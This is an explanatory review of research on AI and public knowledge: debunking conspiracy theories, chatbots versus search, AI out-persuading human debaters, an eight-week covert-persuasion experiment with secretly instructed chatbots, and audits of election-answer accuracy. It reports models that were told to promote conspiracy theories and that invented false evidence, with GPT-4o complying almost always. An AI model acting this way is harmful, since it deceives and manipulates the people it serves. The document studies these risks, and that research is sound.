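| Second | A conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Only taking away the facts clearly weakened the effect. The AI then used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, which did little. The other differences in the first experiment could be due to chance. But that experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, more than half of the whole effect, so a warning or a shorter reply might still have some effect.

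The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that believers ignore unwelcome evidence. Belief fell even among people who said most of their friends and family agreed with the theory. It fell about as much among participants who said they had already heard many arguments against the theory as it did among the others, perhaps because few of those arguments had addressed their own reasons for believing it.

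Most of them remained believers, though. In the first experiment, average belief after the standard conversation was still about 70 out of 100, and only one in six of those who had leaned towards the theory leaned against it afterwards. In the second, nearly one in four did.

The single message kept about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, so the back-and-forth was not essential. Answering the person's own reasons probably matters more. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI conversation with a sheet of 15 checked facts that was the same for everyone. One experiment ran within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, with 472 people who believed conspiracy theories about it. Another, with 1,042 believers, followed the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September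 2025. The AI conversation lowered belief by about 7 points more than a control chat about whether cats or dogs make better companions, while the fact sheet lowered it by only about 1 point more.

Hardly anything was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI had few facts to offer and relied more on advising people not to draw conclusions yet. This seems to have worked about as well. The AI also made mistakes about recent news. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, it wrongly claimed that nobody had murdered him.

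The researchers also compared conversations with each other and found that belief fell further when the AI used more evidence. This is weaker support than the randomised comparisons, because participants help shape their own conversations. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation* (2026) gives the example of a therapist and an internet troll assigned to the same rude chatbot. They will have very different conversations, and any difference in their opinions afterwards may come from who they were to begin with.

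### Chatbots compared with search engines

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with search engines, which people can already use to check political claims. In an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, the researchers randomly assigned 1,147 people in Britain to use either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Before and after, participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about all four.

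Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by a fraction of a point on a seven-point scale. The chatbot group took about 18 minutes and the search group about 20. A small advantage for either tool is still possible, so Luettgau and colleagues' conclusion that the two worked equally well is slightly too strong. They had decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 0.05 as negligible. Their estimate was 0.02, but its margin of error ran from −0.09 to 0.13.

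Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports similar results from two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People learned more with ChatGPT than with no help, but not substantially more than with Google. Those who used ChatGPT did, however, understand what they had researched somewhat better.

These were well-documented subjects, and the researchers had told people to look into them. Aslett and colleagues found that searching can backfire with recent or obscure news stories, and these experiments don't show whether a chatbot would do better with those. For someone already looking for an established fact, a chatbot mostly saves a couple of minutes. It has more to offer someone who would never think to look up a mistaken belief, but he may never raise it with a chatbot either.

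### What makes AI persuasive

The largest study of AI persuasion involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 91,000 conversations, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). In the study, Kobi Hackenburg and his colleagues found that AI persuaded people best when it filled its messages with facts and evidence, and that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

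Hackenburg's team then tested AI against skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. AI moved opinions by about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters (four of them world champions), 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 4.7 for ordinary people.

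The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After eight hours with the tool, they reached 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance.

The gap closed when the researchers held the AI to human speed and message length. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the unrestricted AI wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly. With the limits in place, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

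This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, where halving the length of the AI's replies did not make them less effective. But those shorter conversations still contained about 18 claims, and a conspiracy theory may depend on one or two pieces of evidence that the right fact can undermine. An opinion on immigration usually rests on more evidence, so each additional argument may help a little.

False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up, and they felt they had learned just as much. People who change their minds after hearing 37 claims evidently can't tell which are true, though they may have weighed them sensibly.

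Most of the change also wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and among those who replied, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give an extra 21p of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

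### Talking people into falsehoods

An AI that can talk people out of a false belief might be just as good at talking them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of these theories were false.

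| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the AI gained no advantage from arguing for the truth. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, since it agreed to promote the conspiracy theory 97% of the time. In both experiments, participants thought the AI that argued for the theory made the stronger arguments.

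One participant began 49% confident that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the researchers had the AI correct its false claims. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and few participants changed their minds as much. But someone whose confidence changes this much in one sitting seems to be trusting whatever they heard last, and the accuracy of their final belief was partly luck.

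Costello and colleagues see several reasons for hope. The corrections more than reversed the effect of the lies, and in the first experiment they left average belief about 6 points lower than at the start. Changes of 40 points or more were more common when the AI argued against a theory (16% of participants) than when it argued for one (7%). However, the researchers were ethically required to correct the lies, whereas a propagandist would leave them uncorrected.

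Developers can make models less likely to persuade people of conspiracy theories. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting them and about as effective at debunking them. It sometimes argued against the theory it was told to promote, because the facts contradicted it. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored instructions to promote the theory, even without the accuracy instruction, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

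A rule about accuracy still can't prevent all deception, because carefully chosen true facts can mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 had permission to invent evidence, and about 41% of its claims for the theories were false, compared with 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's, but Claude raised belief in the theories more.

The effect of these conversations on what people say in public may also favour the truth. In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they would be to share it. When the AI had argued against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok had argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, and the increase could be due to chance. Participants didn't publish anything, but they seem to have been more cautious about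 repeating a claim than about believing it.

The objection is correct about what AI can do, and the best answers to it depend on the companies that build the models. Participants could not protect themselves by noticing which AI was lying.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers recruited people and paid them to have the conversation. As with the supervised trials of AI tutors, the results don't show whether people would do this on their own.

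Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used a normal chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

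Velez and colleagues counted support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert argument had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to detect, and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations.

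The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and four in ten participants in that group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically spent about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants who saw more of these remarks were no more persuaded. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less keen to go on using it.

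Timing probably explains part of the gap between 1 and 21. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas many covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times as large as average, but still less than a third of the effect of the open conversation.

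The experiment is reassuring about manipulation through changes to a model's instructions, although a company could instead train a model to be more persuasive. It is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that AI will correct the public's mistakes. If people seldom discuss politics with a chatbot, it has few chances to mislead or correct them. Only 0.3% of conversations were about immigration and 0.04% were about abortion, even though participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week.

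When people do bring politics to an AI, they mostly want help with a task. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that looking up information, writing and working with documents made up about 90% of users' requests in political conversations. Someone who asks for help with a tax form may be mistaken about who pays tax, but the AI has no reason to mention it in that conversation.

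### Judging the next claim

Even people who discuss their beliefs with AI may be no better at assessing the next thing they read. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested this. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with photographs were real or AI-generated fakes. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

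Participants' accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the chatbot's help. When they judged the new items without it, their accuracy was 15 points lower in the last session than in the first. They had become worse at spotting fakes but recognised real news about as well as before.

This is fairly good evidence that the chatbot did not teach people to spot fakes, but weak evidence that it made them worse at it. No comparison group did the same sessions without AI, so boredom or tiredness could explain the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, fell by only about 7 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. And 38 of the 105 people who began the study dropped out or failed attention checks.

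Rani and colleagues also found that participants did better on their own at the start of sessions if the chatbot had asked them more guiding questions, and worse if it had tended to give the answer away at the beginning of their conversations. This fits the finding that students who got finished answers from AI tutors learned less. But a chatbot may ask more questions of people who already think carefully, and guiding questions were not associated with better accuracy during the conversations.

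Other experiments tested whether losing faith in one conspiracy theory makes people doubt others. Two months after the attempt on Trump's life, police found another gunman waiting for him. Costello and colleagues surveyed 270 of the believers from their original experiment. Those who had debated theories about the first attempt with AI had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about the second incident would stay hidden from most people. But debating theories about Kirk's murder had no detectable effect on what people believed about a mass shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later.

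Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because people can believe fewer conspiracy theories without judging them any better. Someone who has become more trusting in general will reject false theories but also miss real conspiracies. In the experiments where AI promoted conspiracy theories, the effect likewise spread to theories that nobody had mentioned, which looks more like a change in general suspicion than a new skill. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to test people on both true and false claims, as the trial in Bihar did.

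An AI could also try to teach the skill itself. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built a tutor that questions people about bad arguments. Suppose someone says a candidate is unfit for office because his friend was involved in a scandal. The tutor splits this into a claim (he is unfit), the evidence for it (the friend's scandal) and the unstated assumption that connects them (that a friend's behaviour tells you about the candidate's). It then asks about whichever part is missing or weak, for example by requesting a case where the friend's actions harmed the candidate's work. It offers a rebuttal only once the argument is complete.

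Chatbots without such a design don't do this well. When Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o play the teacher with simulated students, it failed to challenge the student in about half of the conversations, and in 90% it relied on the same advice to consider the wider context and other perspectives. The 20 people who tried the new tutor rated it above ordinary models. But the researchers measured the quality of the tutoring, not what anyone learned from it, so the study doesn't show whether these people would later notice the same fallacy in a speech.

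## AI as a public source: reach, accuracy and shared knowledge

Some effects of AI appear only when many people rely on the same few chatbots, so experiments on individual users can miss them. A chatbot that gets a registration deadline wrong may give the same wrong date to thousands of voters. And if people who used to ask each other questions on public websites now ask a chatbot in private, nobody else can read the answers.

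### Who asks AI about news and politics

Most Americans don't use AI to follow elections. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, about five weeks before the midterm elections. It found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

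Other polls give different figures, probably because of their wording. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which implies that up to 44% sometimes do. The newsletter Anchor Change reports a poll in which only 9% of voters said they had ever used AI to help them learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. Someone who once asked a chatbot whether a story was true might count as a user in the first poll but not in the second.

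Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed a week of conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and only about one in 10,000 asked whom or what to vote for. This is consistent with the 10% in the poll, because a voter needs to ask that question only once.

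Use of AI for news is growing from a low level. In late 2025, *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* reported that 7% of online news consumers used AI for news, including 15% of those under 25. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 annual survey, 10% of respondents did so, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

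It is unclear whether AI will narrow or widen the gap between well-informed and badly informed people. In a poll described in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 21% of voters of colour planned to use chatbots for political information, compared with 12% of white voters, which suggests that chatbots don't appeal only to people who are already advantaged. But only 9% of undecided voters, who arguably have the most use for information about the candidates, were likely to use one, compared with 15% of those voting for Democrats and 17% of those voting for Republicans. These figures measure what people planned to do, not what they learned, so they can't settle the question.

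### What the audits counted as errors

Several organisations have tested how accurately chatbots answer questions about elections and news. They found faults in anywhere from about 6% to 90% of answers, largely because they counted different things.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which asked seven AI systems about 63 close races using the exact wording of popular Google searches. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, also tested election questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on politics, health and foreign affairs.

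The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, produced the largest international study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity common questions about current affairs. Journalists marked the answers without knowing which assistant had written them (DW, 2025).

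| Audit | Broad measure | Narrower measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner, voting questions in October 2026 | 13.9% had a wrong or outdated fact | 5.9% could mislead a voter |
| ISD, election questions | 29% were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 12% could seriously mislead |
| Forum AI, election questions | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 36% had at least one factual error |
| EBU and BBC, news questions | 45% had a significant problem of any kind | 20% had a major problem with accuracy |

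If a chatbot gives a voter the right date and polling place but doesn't mention that she needs photo identification, ISD could count the answer as incomplete, although every fact in it is correct. Long answers also do badly when a single mistake fails them. An answer with 20 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, has a 33% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰).

Such figures are easy to misread as worse than they are. Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, wrote that people use the tools to check facts and "the tools are getting it wrong nearly every time". If that refers to the 90% figure, it is misleading, because an accurate answer could be marked as a failure for citing poor sources.

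Accuracy varied widely between chatbots in Gardner's test. A third of Claude's answers about voting contained a wrong or outdated fact, as did a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven systems answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. Across all questions, Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors.

When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers were in Spanish. A free tool can widen the gap between language groups in this way even if everyone uses it equally.

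The EBU and BBC figures should be treated with some caution because the broadcasters were judging competitors. Nearly a third of the answers had serious problems with their sources, such as attributing a claim to a broadcaster that hadn't made it. This damages the broadcaster's reputation even when the reader learns something true. According to ASIS International, Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. The figures are also old for a fast-changing technology, though the EBU was still quoting them in July 2026. The assistants had already improved by then, with the share of answers to questions about BBC news that had significant problems falling from 51% to 37% in about eight months.

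If the 12% of adults who said they would use AI to find out how to vote each asked one question, and 5.9% of the answers were potentially misleading, roughly seven adults in a thousand, or nearly two million Americans, would get such an answer. The true number could be higher or lower, since people ask several questions and don't use all the chatbots equally.

Many of these people would find it hard to notice the mistake. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20% of adults said it is easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate. Chatbots could at least send people to their state's election website, but the States United Democracy Center (2026) found that they did so less than half the time. OpenAI's solution, announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), is to have ChatGPT display voting information from Democracy Works, a partner organisation.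 This seems sensible, because there is little reason to have a language model write out a polling date when someone keeps a correct list.

### Chatbots, search engines and foreign propaganda

An error rate of 14% doesn't show that AI leaves voters worse informed, because the search engine or relative they would otherwise have asked can also be wrong.

Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that NPR and NewsGuard tested search engines and popular chatbots with questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. This is encouraging, since Aslett and colleagues found that searching for a false story often makes people more likely to believe it.

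The AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results did worse than the chatbots. People who never chose to use AI also see these summaries, so polls about chatbots may understate how many people get information from AI, including incorrect information.

### How accurate AI could reduce what society knows

Even perfectly accurate answers might do harm if they stopped people from learning things that others need. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this problem mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*.

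In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A patient with a fever needs to know that antibiotics don't kill viruses and whether her infection is viral. Knowing about her own infection is useless if she doesn't know what antibiotics do. When she studies her problem, she learns about her own case and adds a little to general knowledge, which everyone shares. But other people get nearly all the benefit of what she adds, so she studies only as much as her own case is worth to her. General knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear.

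Suppose AI gives her accurate advice about her own case. She studies less, which is a good decision for her. But if everyone else does the same, general knowledge goes out of date faster than people replace it.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure general knowledge by its precision, X, which is higher when people's best estimate is closer to the truth. If people add c to this precision and changes in the world add uncertainty s, the next generation's precision is 1/(s + 1/(X + c)). If s is 0.1, a community with a precision of 5 stays there when each generation adds 5, because 1/(0.1 + 1/10) = 5. If AI halves what people add to 2.5, precision falls to 4.3 in the next generation and eventually settles at 3.9.

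But people wouldn't keep adding 2.5. With less general knowledge, learning about one's own case is less useful, so people study even less, and general knowledge falls again. How far it falls depends on how strongly people respond when studying becomes less rewarding. If a 10% fall in the reward makes people study 10% less, knowledge settles at a lower level. The model can produce a complete collapse only if people respond more than four times as strongly as that. In that case there is a tipping point below which knowledge disappears entirely, and sufficiently accurate AI pushes every community below it.

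Nobody knows how strongly people respond, and the paper doesn't estimate it. A response that large seems unlikely in many areas. Doctors, for example, have to complete years of training however good the AI is. The model's milder result is more plausible. In that result, moderately accurate AI makes people better off, but further improvements eventually make them worse off.

The baseline model also assumes that AI gives advice about particular cases without spreading general knowledge. This is its least realistic assumption, because anyone can ask a chatbot why antibiotics don't work on viruses. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension and find that general knowledge still declines unless AI's ability to pool what people know improves fast enough to make up for their reduced effort. They also consider AI that discovers things on its own, as it already does in mathematics,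 where computers can check the proofs. In that case, general knowledge never falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it.

Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that each generation in the model consists of identical people and disappears before the next arrives. In reality, generations overlap, and grandmothers teach their grandchildren. People also differ in how much they like learning. Someone who studies birds for pleasure won't stop because an AI can identify them, and a few such people in each field might preserve its knowledge.

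The policy proposals are harder to accept than the model. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarises the best policy as a temporary ban on AI agents, to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent limit on their accuracy. But the paper judges policies by average welfare over an endless future, so the welfare of people who live through the ban has almost no effect on the result. The policy would also mean giving patients worse advice to prevent a collapse that may never happen. Better ways of sharing what people learn would help in every version of the model and wouldn't require making AI worse.

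The number of AI systems people use may also matter. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model AI systems that pool people's knowledge. In their model, specialised systems, each trained on local data or a single topic, reliably improve learning. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse in at least one area. A public that relies on a few general chatbots is closer to having one global system than many specialised ones.

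### Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and local newspapers

Some evidence suggests that people have begun to share less knowledge publicly. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who measured the decline, compared the site with Russian and Chinese equivalents whose users had less access to ChatGPT, so a worldwide loss of interest in such sites is unlikely to explain the decline. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research, which two of them worked on, suggesting that people read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT handles well.

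How much shared knowledge is lost when people post less depends on what they would have posted. Nothing is lost if a beginner asks a chatbot a question that Stack Overflow answered ten years ago, but if an engineer solves a rare problem with a chatbot's help and never writes it up, the next person to face it has to start again. The evidence supports the first step of the model, that AI reduces what people contribute, but doesn't show that anyone's decisions have become worse as a result. Kallel, who criticises popular summaries of the model, argues that catastrophe is not guaranteed.

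Newspapers could face a similar problem. Local and regional outlets supplied 17% of the citations in Gardner's test, more than national ones did. Yet only one in four ChatGPT users say they click on links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). A local paper that loses its readers to chatbots will probably earn less and report less, and the chatbots will then have less to cite. AI-written articles may replace some of the lost reporting. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote at least part of about 9% of American news articles. If a chatbot cites articles that a chatbot wrote, several of them could agree because they share the same mistake.

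### Checking claims and finding common ground

AI could also improve public discussion by helping people check what they hear. In Verasight's poll, about 24% of adults said they use chatbots to fact-check something they saw online or heard from someone. Professional fact-checks seldom reach the people who have read the false story, but a chatbot can check whatever claim a person brings to it, including one that no journalist has covered. However, people have to doubt a claim enough to ask about it. Some also use chatbots to support their own side, with 8% of adults in the same poll saying they use them to gather information to win an argument.

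AI can also make long or dull sources usable. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how David Rand, who has studied AI persuasion, prepared to vote in a school board election by giving an AI an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asking which candidates suited him best. Few voters would watch the whole video, and local elections get little news coverage, so even an imperfect summary could leave many of them better informed. In AP-NORC's poll on facts, 46% of respondents thought AI would make complicated information easier to understand, but only 22% thought AI would make it easier to know which information about the government is true.

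An AI can also help a group find what its members agree on. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. People in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question, and the AI drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support. The group criticised the draft they liked best, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together.

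That is a fairly narrow win, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The participants had also agreed to take part in a discussion, unlike most people in a political argument. The Habermas Machine writes statements that a group can agree on, but it doesn't check facts. If five people believed that antibiotics cure flu, it could write a clear and balanced statement of that belief, and all five would probably endorse it.
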